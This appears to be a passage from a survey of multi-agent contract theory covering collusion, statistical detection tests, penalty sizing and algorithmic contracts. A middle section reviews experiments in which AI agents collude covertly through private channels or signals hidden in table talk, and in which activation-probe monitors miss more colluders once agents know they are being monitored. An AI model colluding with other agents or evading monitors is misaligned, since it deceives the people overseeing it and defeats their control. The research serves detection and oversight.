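The proof treats reporting as a single choice, and its conclusion can fail when the same agents expect to keep working together. Suppose two agents each gain 1 a round by colluding, the manager never discovers them without a report, and the deposit is 2. In a single round, each prefers to report and collect 2. If they expect many more rounds and their discount factor is 0.9, silence is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to each, so neither reports. The deposit would have to exceed 10 to break their agreement, or 100 if the discount factor were 0.99. The theorem still holds if M includes all the tasks the agents will ever share, but few agents could post a deposit that large.

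Agents who interact repeatedly can also take turns informing on each other. Each agent wins back in the next round what it lost in the last, and the pair keeps whatever it gained before the manager confirmed each report. To prevent this, the manager has to separate or exclude colluders as well as fine them.

The laboratory evidence is more encouraging. Rewards for reporting brought prices down to the competitive level, even though subjects played repeatedly. But the subjects could discuss only prices, not how to punish an informer, whereas Liu and colleagues assume that AI agents communicate freely.

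A race to report also requires each agent to fear that its partner will choose differently. Two copies of one model may expect to make the same choice. In the running example, with a reward of 6 and a fine of 10, two agents that both report lose an average of 2 each, while two that both stay silent can each expect to gain 5.3. Either agent would gain by being the only informer, but copies that expect to choose alike would both stay silent.

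## Testing for collusion and changing the contract

When no colluder informs, the principal can look for signs of collusion in her agents' results, and an operator of AI agents can also inspect the models' internals. Either can then write a contract that cuts pay when a test indicates collusion. But tests miss some colluders and flag some honest agents, and both kinds of error affect how large the cut has to be.

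### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an agent gains g by colluding. The test's hit rate, h, is the chance that it flags an agent that colluded, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it flags one that didn't. If a flagged agent pays a fine of F, a colluder expects to pay hF and an honest agent fF. Collusion is then unprofitable if

g − hF ≤ −fF, which is the same as F ≥ g/(h − f).

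Under the relative bonus of 25, the two agents each gain 2 a period by shirking together. If a test catches 60 per cent of colluders and accuses 10 per cent of honest agents, the fine must be at least 2/(0.6 − 0.1) = 4 to deter collusion. If the test catches only 20 per cent of colluders, the minimum fine rises to 2/(0.2 − 0.1) = 20.

Honest agents bear part of this. They expect to pay 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 a period with the first test and 0.1 × 20 = 2 with the second. Their rent under the relative bonus is only 1.0, so with the second test they would do better to refuse the contract. In general, wrongful fines exceed the rent, R, if

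fg/(h − f) > R, which is the same as h/f < 1 + g/R.

The right-hand side is 3 here, so the test has to flag colluders at least three times as often as it flags honest agents.

Wrongful fines needn't cost the principal anything if agents are risk-neutral and can afford to pay them. With the second test, she could pay each agent 1.0 more and collect 2 in fines on average, which would reduce her net cost to 1.0, the cost of the effort. Risk-averse agents would want more than the extra 1.0. Under limited liability, an agent that has posted 10 can't pay a fine of 20. If fines are capped at 10, h must exceed f by at least 0.2.

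A fine that deters all collusion is also uncomfortable to enforce, because everyone who pays it is innocent. The principal must still collect it, or it will no longer deter collusion.

She can get a better test by waiting for the results of several periods. Both agents succeed 82 per cent of the time when both work, and 58 per cent of the time when both shirk. The table compares two rules. One imposes a fine after every period without a joint success, and the other imposes a fine after any ten periods with six or fewer joint successes.

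| Test | Colluders flagged | Honest pairs flagged | Smallest fine per agent | Wrongful fines per agent, per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each period | 42% | 18% | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| After ten periods | 67% | 9% | 35 | 0.3 |

The longer test brings wrongful fines below the rent. But the agents have gained 20 each by the time it ends, so the fine, and the deposit behind it, has to be about four times as large. Agents who take turns working gain just as much but would fail the ten-period test only 46 per cent of the time, so the fine would have to be 54 to deter them.

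### Using the test to open an investigation

Competition authorities rarely punish firms on statistics alone. Chassang and Ortner (2022) write in *Regulating Collusion* that successful prosecution in the United States seems to require evidence that the firms communicated, which suspicious prices rarely provide. Plaintiffs have instead used price data to persuade a court to hear the case, which then gave them access to the firms' private documents. In 2007, the Supreme Court made this first step harder by ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that parallel behaviour by firms does not suffice. Chassang and Ortner understand that the ruling was meant to keep plaintiffs from using frivolous lawsuits to search for evidence, and they think well-designed statistical tests could meet the new standard.

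A principal can follow the same two steps by auditing every agent that the test flags. Suppose the audit finds proof half the time if the agent colluded and never if it didn't. With the first test, the combined hit rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the false-alarm rate is zero, so the fine must be 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7. With the weaker test, the fine is 20, as before, but honest agents no longer pay any of it. The principal instead pays to audit one honest agent in ten, which may be cheap if an audit means reading logs she already has.

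### When a test holds a cartel together

A badly chosen test can make collusion easier. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which firms with no costs bid for a contract each period, and the buyer pays at most 1. If they all bid 1, they share the profit, but any of them could bid slightly less and take nearly all of it. Firms too impatient to resist doing so end up competing, and the price falls to zero.

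Now suppose an authority fines every firm if the winning price ever jumps up or down, because a jump may mean that a cartel has formed or broken up. A firm that undercuts the others sets off a price war, which makes the price jump, so the firm has to pay the fine. A large enough fine serves as the punishment that the cartel lacked, so nobody undercuts and the firms can keep the price at 1. A principal would make the same mistake if she fined both agents whenever their results suddenly improved, since an agent that stopped shirking would risk the fine.

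Ortner and colleagues recommend "asymptotically safe" tests. Given enough data, a firm that competes almost certainly passes such a test, whatever its costs and even if the other firms collude. A firm that leaves a cartel and competes will therefore pass too, so the cartel can't use the test to threaten it. They prove that applying safe tests to individual firms does not significantly widen the range of agreements a cartel can enforce, and that it makes some cartels collapse.

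They also find signs in Japanese procurement auctions that cartels adapt to screening. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, studied this more directly by showing a random group of Japanese firms evidence of their illegal bid-rigging. The firms changed how they bid, and the statistical test for collusion no longer rejected the hypothesis that they were competing. But Kawai and Nakabayashi found evidence that the firms kept colluding. So if a principal measures a test's hit rate before her agents learn about the test, that rate may overstate how well the test will work afterwards.

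### A contract with a built-in test

Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta (2021), in *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection*, combine a payment rule, a test and a penalty in one contract. They have in mind applications such as networks of privately owned sensors. Each of two agents produces an output, X, equal to its effort plus random noise. An effort of a costs an agent of type θ an amount a²/(2θ), so a higher type finds work easier. The principal has a limited budget and pays agent i

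wᵢ = Xᵢ(λ − X₁ − X₂),

where λ is a number she chooses. The more the two agents produce together, the less she pays for each unit. Economists know this structure from Cournot's model of two firms whose combined output pushes down the market price.

An agent that acts alone, and expects its partner to do the same, chooses the effort

aᵢ = λθᵢ(θⱼ + 1)/[(2θ₁ + 1)(2θ₂ + 1) − θ₁θ₂],

where j is the other agent. If both agents are of type 1, the principal does best to set λ = 1, and each agent's effort is 2/(9 − 1) = 0.25. (The payoffs below ignore noise, which lowers an agent's average pay by the same amount whatever it does.)

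Each unit an agent produces reduces its partner's pay, so agents who collude produce less. Aguiar and colleagues suppose that two agents of the same type together supply what one such agent would supply alone, λθ/(2θ + 1), and split the effort equally. In the example, this comes to 1/3 in total, or 0.167 each. If the agents differ in type, the higher type does all the work and pays the other to do nothing.

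| | Effort per agent | Payoff per agent | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | 0.25 | 0.0938 | 0.25 |
| Collusion as Aguiar and colleagues model it | 0.167 | 0.0972 | 0.11 |
| Collusion that is best for the agents | 0.20 | 0.1000 | 0.16 |

The stake of collusion is tiny. The two agents gain 0.007 between them, and the principal loses twenty times as much.

Aguiar and colleagues find that agents of the same type gain from this plan only if their type is above about 0.64. Agents of lower types can still gain by colluding on a milder plan. Because each agent's output always lowers the other's pay, some joint reduction in effort always benefits both. For example, two agents of type 0.5 can raise their payoffs from 0.080 to 0.083 by cutting their effort from 0.20 to 0.17.

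If the principal and the agents deal with each other only a limited number of times, the agents keep these gains. In an open-ended relationship, she can respond as follows:

1. She collects n outputs from each agent and works out each agent's average.
2. She flags an agent if its average differs from the honest effort by ε or more.
3. If she flags both agents, she changes the payment rule to penalise them for the rest of the relationship. Otherwise she leaves it alone.
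4. She repeats the test with the next n outputs.

### How many observations the test needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of many independent observations strays far from its expected value. Here it implies that the chance of flagging an honest agent is at most

2 exp(−2nε²/r²),

where r is the distance between the largest and smallest possible noise. Aguiar and colleagues use this to show that the chance of a wrong verdict falls to zero as n grows, provided that the relationship lasts much longer than one round of testing.

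Suppose the noise lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so it can be as large as the honest effort. Then r is 0.5. The principal can set ε at 0.042, half the gap between the honest effort of 0.25 and the collusive effort of 0.167. To keep the false-alarm rate for each agent at or below 1 per cent, the bound requires 382 observations. The bound is cautious because it covers every kind of noise within this range. If all values in the range were equally likely, about 80 observations would be enough.

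The penalty doesn't need to be severe. An agent that colludes for 382 periods gains about 1.3 in total. If the penalty is an end to its pay, the agent loses 0.094 in every later period, and these losses add up to more than the gain after about 15 periods (a little longer if the agent is impatient).

The number of observations the principal needs rises with the inverse square of the effect she wants to detect. If the agents choose the plan that is best for them, they cut their effort by 0.05 instead of 0.083, and she needs 1,060 observations. If they cut it by only 0.01, she needs about 26,500, and they still get more than a third of the largest gain available to them. She also needs more observations if they collude fully but only occasionally, because the test uses an average. A guarantee that holds as the number of observations grows without limit is therefore of little use to a principal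 who has a few hundred results.

The test also relies on the principal knowing each agent's type. Under the same contract, two honest agents of type 0.5 would each choose an effort of 0.20, the same as two colluding agents of type 1. If she doesn't know which pair she has hired, she can't find out from output data, however much she collects. The test flags averages that are too high as well as too low, so two agents who had become better at their work could trigger the penalty.

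Penalising agents only when both are flagged protects honest agents well if their false alarms are independent, because a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each agent becomes 0.01 per cent for the pair. But if the same chance events affect both agents, their false alarms tend to occur together. In the worst case, the rate for the pair stays at 1 per cent per test, and half of all honest pairs would face a permanent penalty within 69 tests.

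### Removing the stake instead of testing for it

In this example the principal doesn't need a test. She could pay each agent a piece rate of 0.5 on its own output. An agent of type 1 would then choose an effort of 0.5 and keep 0.125 after the cost of that effort. As with the individual bonus, the stake of collusion would be zero. The principal would pay out 0.5 for an output of 1 and keep 0.5, twice what the coupled contract earns her when nobody colludes.

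One advantage of the coupled contract is that it limits the principal's total bill. With λ = 1, the two payments add up to the total output times one minus the total output, which never exceeds 0.25. The piece rate of 0.5 costs her 0.5. But even if she wants to spend only 0.25 on average, a piece rate of about 0.35 would bring her an output of 0.71 and a profit of 0.46. Unless she needs a hard cap on spending, she is paying for a test to detect collusion that her own contract gave the agents a reason to attempt. The principal in the relative-bonus example may find a test worth having, because linking her agents' pay lets her filter out shared luck.

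### Testing after every period

A principal who keeps repeating an ordinary test will eventually accuse an honest pair. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. The principal keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each period, she multiplies the score by the probability of that period's result under collusion divided by its probability under honest work.

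Under the relative bonus, a joint success multiplies the score by 0.58/0.82 = 0.71, and any other result multiplies it by 0.42/0.18 = 2.33. If the agents are honest, the average multiplier is 0.82 × 0.71 + 0.18 × 2.33 = 1, so the score does not tend to rise. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100. The principal can therefore check after every period indefinitely and still wrongly accuse at most 1 per cent of honest pairs.

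The score reaches 100 after roughly 30 periods if both agents shirk, and after about 77 if they take turns working. Each agent gains 2 a period until then, so the deposits have to cover about 60 in the first case and 150 in the second. The method also requires the principal to know how likely each result is under honest work, since a small error in the 0.82 would make an honest pair's score drift upwards.

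### Reading collusion from inside the models

An operator may learn little from results about how AI agents reached them, but if she runs the models herself, she can also use their activations as evidence. These are large sets of numbers that a model computes as it processes text, and she can record them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise some property from these numbers, such as whether the model is lying. Rose and colleagues applied probes to groups of agents.

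In their basic task, four agents discuss a decision and vote on it. In half of the runs, two of the four have secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. The probe learns from 50 such scenarios to tell colluders from honest agents, and gives each agent a score. Rose and colleagues combine the four scores in several ways. Taking the highest score works best when a single agent stands out. Subtracting the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest works best when two agents stand out moderately. The best method therefore depends on how many agents collude and how clearly it shows, which the principal doesn't know in advance. No method was best in every case in the experiments.

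Rose and colleagues report most results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. They tested four models with publicly available parameters.

- On the committee task, the best method reached 1.00 for every model.
- On six different tasks, including sabotage of a code review and manipulation of a stock price, the best average for each model ranged from 0.72 to 0.93.
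- In blackjack games where one player secretly signalled the card count to another through ordinary table talk, the best method reached 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts and with some examples to learn from, caught 11 of 20 collusive games.

The penalty formula needs a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and a detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor hit rate when false alarms have to be rare. For one model, Llama-3.1-70B, Rose and colleagues set the threshold at 1 per cent false alarms. The best method then caught every collusive blackjack game but only 38 per cent of the collusive runs on the six other tasks. These figures are rough because there were only 36 honest runs across the six tasks, so a single false alarm would put the rate at 2.8 per cent.

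A hit rate of 38 per cent can still deter collusion. If the gain from colluding is 2 and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, the fine has to be 2/(0.38 − 0.01) = 5.4, and honest agents expect to lose only 0.05 to false alarms. The same hit rate is far less useful where a single act of collusion could do more damage than any fine could repay. Detection was also harder in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the best AUROC on the six tasks was 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.88 for two among four.

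### Whether a probe detects the instruction or the decision

Every colluder in these experiments had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman (*What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, November 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions and refused. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B, and compared 1,000 attempts at collusion with 1,900 honest discussions.

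They describe three ways an evaluation can make a detector look better than it is. The simplest is to score a discussion after the vote. When scored this way, a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it detects nothing before the vote.

A second problem affects comparisons with monitors that read the agents' messages. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built the best detector they could from public positions, and it caught 5 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Text monitors therefore do badly here mainly because the public record contains so little evidence of collusion.

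The third problem is the instructions themselves. A probe trained in the same way as Rose and colleagues' could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt the detector from *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. The detector flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers.

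Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stricter probe whose honest examples included refusers and other innocent look-alikes. It caught 86 per cent of attempts with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But each refuser's prompt included a note saying that the agent had decided not to take part. When they removed the instructions and private messages from what the model read, but left the agents' public messages unchanged, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The stricter probe also flagged 59 per cent of the groups whose members received the instructions without such a note but never acted on them.

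This matters for a contract because the penalty formula compares an agent that colludes with one that could have colluded but chose not to. The relevant false-alarm rate is therefore the rate among agents that had the opportunity to collude. The table applies the formula to Mohsin and Rahman's figures, again with a gain of 2.

| Detector | Who counts as honest | Colluders flagged | Honest flagged | Smallest fine | Wrongful fines |
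|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt detector | Agents without instructions | 88% | 19% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Rebuilt detector | Agents who refused | 88% | 85% | 67 | 57 |
| Stricter probe | All honest discussions | 86% | 1% | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Stricter probe | Groups that never acted | 90% | 59% | 6.5 | 3.8 |

With a rent of 1.0, an agent would accept the contract in the first and third rows and refuse it in the other two. If the detector mostly detects instructions, an agent has little reason to ignore them, because it will probably be fined whether or not it follows them.

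Mohsin and Rahman therefore trained another probe on agents that all had the same prompt and were free to join or refuse, so the probe couldn't rely on differences in the instructions. It separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98, and it still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instructions. So the activations contain some information about the agent's decision. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, though, the probe's best version caught only 45 per cent of attempts, and training it on more examples didn't help.

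A detector that recognises instructions is still useful, for example when an outsider has given them to an agent without the operator's knowledge. It may also recognise a goal that the model acquired in training. Mohsin and Rahman trained one version of the model on the replies of colluders, with the instructions removed, and another on the replies of honest agents. The stricter probe distinguished the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, although no prompt mentioned collusion. But at the alarm threshold that had given 1 per cent false alarms on the original task, it flagged every group with the colluding version and also 21 per cent of groups with the honest one. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms, but it flagged only 14 per cent of the colluding groups.

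Smaller changes also affected the error rates. A threshold set to give 1 per cent false alarms on the committee task gave 2.5 per cent on a code-review task. The hit rate fell from 87 to 71 per cent when agents learned that a monitor was reading their activations, and to 55 per cent when colluders were also told to avoid detection. Mohsin and Rahman recovered much of the loss by resetting the threshold. A principal who sets a fine in a contract in advance would have to allow for such shifts, because the right fine depends on the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

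Contracts are mainly meant to deter collusion that nobody ordered, and the evidence for probes is weakest for that kind of collusion. Both studies tested their probes in the code-checking environment that Cahyono later adapted. Rose and colleagues' best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of their five methods did no better than chance. They note that some of the agents may have judged badly without meaning to collude. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also performed at chance, while a simple classifier that counted words in the agents' messages reached 0.89, because the agents openly discussed what they were doing. Rose and colleagues found such admissions in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds, but they searched the agents' stated justifications and reflections.

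## Computing and learning contracts for many agents

The contracts described so far mostly involve two or three parties, few enough to work out by hand. A principal with 30 agents has more than a billion possible teams to choose from, so she needs an algorithm. Algorithmic contract theory studies which contracts a computer can find in a reasonable time and how close they come to the best one.

### The least share for each agent

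In *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues study a single project that is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each agent i either works, at cost cᵢ, or shirks. If the agents in a set S work, the project succeeds with probability f(S). The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and promises each agent i a share αᵢ of the reward.

An agent in the team S is willing to work if

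αᵢf(S) − cᵢ ≥ αᵢf(S without i).

The least share that satisfies this is

αᵢ = cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S without i)],

which is the agent's cost divided by its marginal contribution, the amount it adds to the chance of success. An agent that adds little is therefore expensive to motivate, because its pay hardly depends on whether it works.

Suppose one agent working alone succeeds with probability 0.6, two succeed with probability 0.9, success is worth 1 to the principal, and effort costs each agent 0.1. If the principal hires one agent, she must promise it a 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 share of the reward, and she keeps 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5 on average. If she hires both, each adds only 0.3 to the probability of success, so each needs a share of 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, and she keeps 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 on average. She does better with one agent, although the second would add 0.3 in expected value at a cost of 0.1.

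In this example, all parties together would earn 0.7 with two agents and 0.5 with one. Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts*, show that such losses are limited when each agent adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one. The principal's best profit is then at least a fifth of the most that all parties could earn together from any team whose shares add up to at most 1.

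### Why the best team is hard to find

The principal wants the team that maximises her profit,

g(S) = (1 − the sum of the least shares in S) × f(S).

This is difficult even if each agent adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, whoever else works. Suppose agent A adds 0.40 and needs a share of 0.40, B adds 0.30 and needs 0.25, and C adds 0.25 and needs 0.15. A is the most profitable agent to hire alone, earning the principal 0.24. But the best team is B and C, which earns her 0.33, while all three would earn her only 0.19. Every share she gives away reduces what she keeps from the other agents' work, so she can't tell whether an agent is worth hiring without knowing the rest of the team.

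Dütting and colleagues prove that finding the best team is NP-hard even in this simple case, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large group. The principal can still get as close as she likes to the best profit in a reasonable time. This is no longer possible when the reward function is submodular, meaning that each agent adds less to a larger team. The algorithms then guarantee only a constant fraction of the best profit, however many agents there are.

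The algorithm of Dütting and colleagues looks for a team in which every agent adds a lot relative to its cost, cᵢ. Suppose each member's contribution, mᵢ, is at least √(2cᵢf(S)). Its share of the reward, cᵢ/mᵢ, is then at most mᵢ/(2f(S)). With diminishing returns, the contributions add up to no more than f(S), so the shares total at most half the reward. To find such a team, the algorithm sets a price for each agent, picks the team whose value minus its total price is highest, and drops some agents if the team is too large.

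Aharoni and colleagues guarantee 1/468 of the best profit if the algorithm can only look up a given team's chance of success, and 1/188 if it can also look up which team is best at given prices. The earlier guarantees were about 1/642 and 1/258. These are worst cases, so a typical result may be much better, but the principal can't rely on that. Dütting and colleagues construct cases where beating about 97 per cent of the best profit would take an impractical number of queries. If agents make each other more productive, no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best profit unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

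*Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) shows that if the principal can see each agent's own result, she can pay each agent based on that result alone without losing anything. The agents then have no reason to collude. The principal still has to decide how much effort to pay each agent for, which remains hard to compute because her reward depends on all the results together.

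### Why these shares deter joint shirking

The principal uses only the incentive constraint to set the smallest possible shares. These shares still deter any group within the team from shirking together, provided that adding workers never reduces the chance of success.

- An agent in D now expects αᵢf(S without D). This is at most αᵢf(S without i), what it would get by shirking alone, because fewer agents are working. By the incentive constraint, that is at most αᵢf(S) − cᵢ, what it gets if everyone works.
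- An agent that keeps working bears the same cost as before and receives its share less often.

Nobody gains, so the colluders' total payoff can't rise and they have nothing to divide through side payments. In the example with two hired agents, each nets 0.2 if both work. If both shirk, each saves 0.1 but loses 0.3. The relative bonus did not rule out gains from collusion, because an agent collected the bonus more often when its peer shirked.

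*Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (2014) contains a related result for agents who can coordinate but can't compensate each other. When the principal pays what it takes to induce her preferred plan, no group of agents can deviate together in a way that leaves every member strictly better off. The result fails if the plan has two or more agents choosing at random whether to work.

The argument also fails if a half-finished job is worse than none. Suppose two engineers can replace an old computer system. The system will work well with probability 0.9 if both do their part, 0.3 if only one does, and 0.5 if neither does and the old system stays. With an effort cost of 0.1, the least share is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. Each engineer then nets 0.05 if both work and 0.083 if neither does, so they would agree to do nothing. To prevent this, the principal would have to raise each share to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4.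 She would then keep only 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 she gets without hiring anyone.

### Collusion that the shares do not prevent

The model assumes that the principal can tell whether the project succeeded. If the agents can fake a success, their shares of the reward give them a reason to do so. The two agents with shares of 1/3 earn 0.4 between them by working honestly. If a faked success always passed for a real one, they could collect 0.67 without working, and they would earn more than by working honestly as long as faking cost them less than 0.27 in total.

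The principal must also know what effort costs. If she has to ask, the same two agents can each claim a cost of 0.2 instead of 0.1. She still hires only one, but now gives it a share of 1/3, so her profit falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the hired agent gains 0.1 to split with the other. Neither agent could gain by overstating its cost alone, because she would hire whichever agent claimed the lower cost.

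A hired agent may also secretly pass the work to someone the principal didn't hire. Suppose one agent succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 0.40, another with probability 0.85 at a cost of 0.36, and the two together with probability 0.95. The principal does best by hiring the first agent for a share of 0.44, which leaves her a profit of 0.50. But the first agent can pay the second to do the job instead. The two of them gain about 0.02, and her profit falls to 0.47. The proof doesn't cover this case because one agent starts working as the other stops.

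Contracts that use private instructions are also vulnerable to agents who share those instructions. *Multi-Agent Contract Design Beyond Binary Actions* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) studies contracts in which the principal randomly chooses a plan, tells each agent only its own part, and bases everyone's pay on the whole plan. The paper shows that this can earn her arbitrarily more than any fixed contract. But like Rahman's planted cases, the scheme relies on agents not knowing what she told the others. Its constraints ensure only that no agent gains by disobeying while the rest follow instructions, so they don't protect her from agents who compare instructions first.

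### Coordination on a bad equilibrium

Agents may also shirk without wanting to. Suppose two agents succeed with probability 0.9 together but only 0.2 alone, and effort again costs 0.1. The smallest share that makes an agent work when its partner works is 0.1/0.7 = 0.14. With that share, an agent that expects its partner to shirk would earn only 0.03 more by working, which is less than its effort costs, so both may shirk, as under the joint bonus of 6.25. Most of this literature avoids the problem by assuming that agents choose the equilibrium best for the principal.

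Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, show how to drop that assumption when agents have diminishing returns. Their Doubling Lemma says that if the principal slightly more than doubles the shares, every equilibrium has at least half of the original team's chance of success. When each agent simply works or shirks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let S be the original team, and let W be the agents who work in some equilibrium after the shares double.
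2. If an agent in S shirks even at twice its old share, working would add less than half as much to W as it added to S.
3. With diminishing returns, the amounts that agents add to S total no more than f(S). Bringing back all the shirkers would therefore add at most f(S)/2 to W.
4. With the shirkers back, the chance of success would be at least f(S), so W must already provide at least f(S)/2.

Doubling works only if the original shares are small. For the two agents with shares of 1/3 each, doubling would give away 4/3 of the reward. The algorithm therefore looks for a team whose least shares add up to no more than a quarter, or else relies on a single agent.

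*Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to coarse correlated equilibria, in which agents may coordinate their choices, for example by responding to a common signal, as long as none of them would do better by committing in advance to a fixed action. This matters for AI agents because the behaviour of agents that learn by trial and error tends towards these equilibria. With diminishing returns, the principal can scale up the shares so that every coarse correlated equilibrium earns her at least a constant fraction of the best profit.

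The same guarantee is impossible for XOS rewards, a slightly broader class. Rewards are XOS, for example, when each agent adds a fixed amount to each of several possible projects and only the most successful project counts. For some XOS rewards, every contract has an equilibrium that earns the principal far less than the best equilibrium would. The theorem also does not cover groups of agents that deviate together, because a coarse correlated equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one agent at a time.

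### Contracts learned by reinforcement learning

The algorithms described so far require each agent's cost and each team's chance of success. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can work without this information. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues developed an early version of this approach for tasks with many steps. At each step, the principal sees the current state and offers a payment for every possible outcome. The agent then chooses a hidden action, which determines the probability of each outcome. The outcome determines the payment and the next state.

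With two actions and two outcomes, the payment at the last step follows the single-agent bonus formula. At earlier steps, the principal also has to consider how the current outcome affects what the agent can earn later.

The algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. Start with any payments, such as zero.
2. Find the agent's best response to those payments.
3. Find the principal's best payments, given how the agent would respond.
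4. Repeat until the payments stop changing.

For a task with T steps, this takes at most T + 1 rounds. The payments become correct for the last step first, then for each earlier step in turn. In the resulting equilibrium, the principal never relies on a promise or threat she would not want to carry out later.

A learned contract is only approximate, and a payment slightly below the minimum needed for the intended action can make the agent switch to a different one. Ivanov and colleagues show that small extra payments can offset such errors. In tests on random decision trees without these extra payments, the learned contracts came within 1 to 2 per cent of the best profit.

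Ivanov and colleagues then tried the method on two agents in the Coin Game. A red and a blue player move around a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps and collect coins. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Their total earnings are highest if each takes only coins of its own colour, but selfish players take both. The principal was trained to maximise the players' total earnings while paying out as little as possible. It learned payments that achieved the best possible total and amounted to just over 30 per cent of it. When new players were trained from scratch under these payments, they followed the principal's recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states. Paying both players a fixed percentage of the total, with the same budget, worked much less well.

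The principal could see what both players did, so this experiment is weaker evidence about hidden action than the single-agent model suggests. She also made following her advice the best choice for each player, whatever the other did. That guards against a bad equilibrium but not always against collusion, as the relative bonus showed.

To check the contract, Ivanov and colleagues held one player's behaviour fixed and compared the other's earnings with what it would have earned by following the advice. On average the two amounts were about equal. A principal could run the same check for collusion by training one program to control both players and maximise their combined earnings and payments. If the program earned more for the pair than the recommended play would, the contract would not be collusion-proof.

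### Searching for contracts in 2026

More recent methods search over contracts for several learning agents at once. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with five harvesters, in which the principal can recruit up to five cleaners and pay them by taxing the harvesters. Testing a contract meant training a group of agents under it, so the paper uses a statistical model to choose which 20 contracts to try. The best one recruited all five cleaners at a tax rate of 0.04. A harvester then earned about 50, compared with 30 when there were no cleaners. The cleaners earned only 0.28, barely above the zero they required to take part.

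*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) replaces this repeated training with a neural network that estimates how agents will respond to a contract. A second network can then adjust the contract directly. The method does not evaluate a contract by assuming that agents will reach the equilibrium most favourable to the principal, so its contracts are more robust when agents reach a different equilibrium.

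Neither method includes side contracts. Molina Concha and colleagues require that no agent gains by deviating alone and that every agent is willing to take part. Agents in these games could still learn to collude tacitly during training, but the search would detect this only if the principal's results suffered.

### Learning while the work goes on

A principal may also have to learn what to pay agents while employing them. Researchers measure her performance by her regret, the total profit she loses compared with using the best single contract from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, her average loss per round approaches zero.

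Most of the results concern one agent at a time. In their introduction for computer scientists, Dütting and colleagues report that a principal who gives the agent a fixed share of the reward can keep her regret after S rounds to about S^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 after a million rounds, or 1 per cent of the reward per round. If she can set a separate payment for each of m possible results, her regret in the worst case grows at least as fast as S^(1 − 1/(m + 2)). With eight possible results, this is about 250,000 after a million rounds. The more flexible contract may be better, but she can take far too long to find it.

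The principal can learn faster if the agent's options are simpler. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies agents who either work or shirk and differ only in their cost of effort. Regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), regardless of the number of possible results, and as √T if the agent's cost never changes.

These guarantees depend on how agents behave while the principal is learning. According to *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), earlier work found that without assumptions about how agents respond, regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret can grow more slowly if, for example, agents choose whatever has worked best for them so far. But an agent that plans further ahead, or a group of them acting together, could shirk early on so that the principal thinks it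 must pay more for their effort.

The main new result for several agents concerns a different kind of uncertainty, about which agents will be available. *Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, August 2026) studies a principal who hires agents as they arrive. She knows each agent's costs, potential contribution and probability of being available. She must offer agents a share as soon as they arrive and can't withdraw it.

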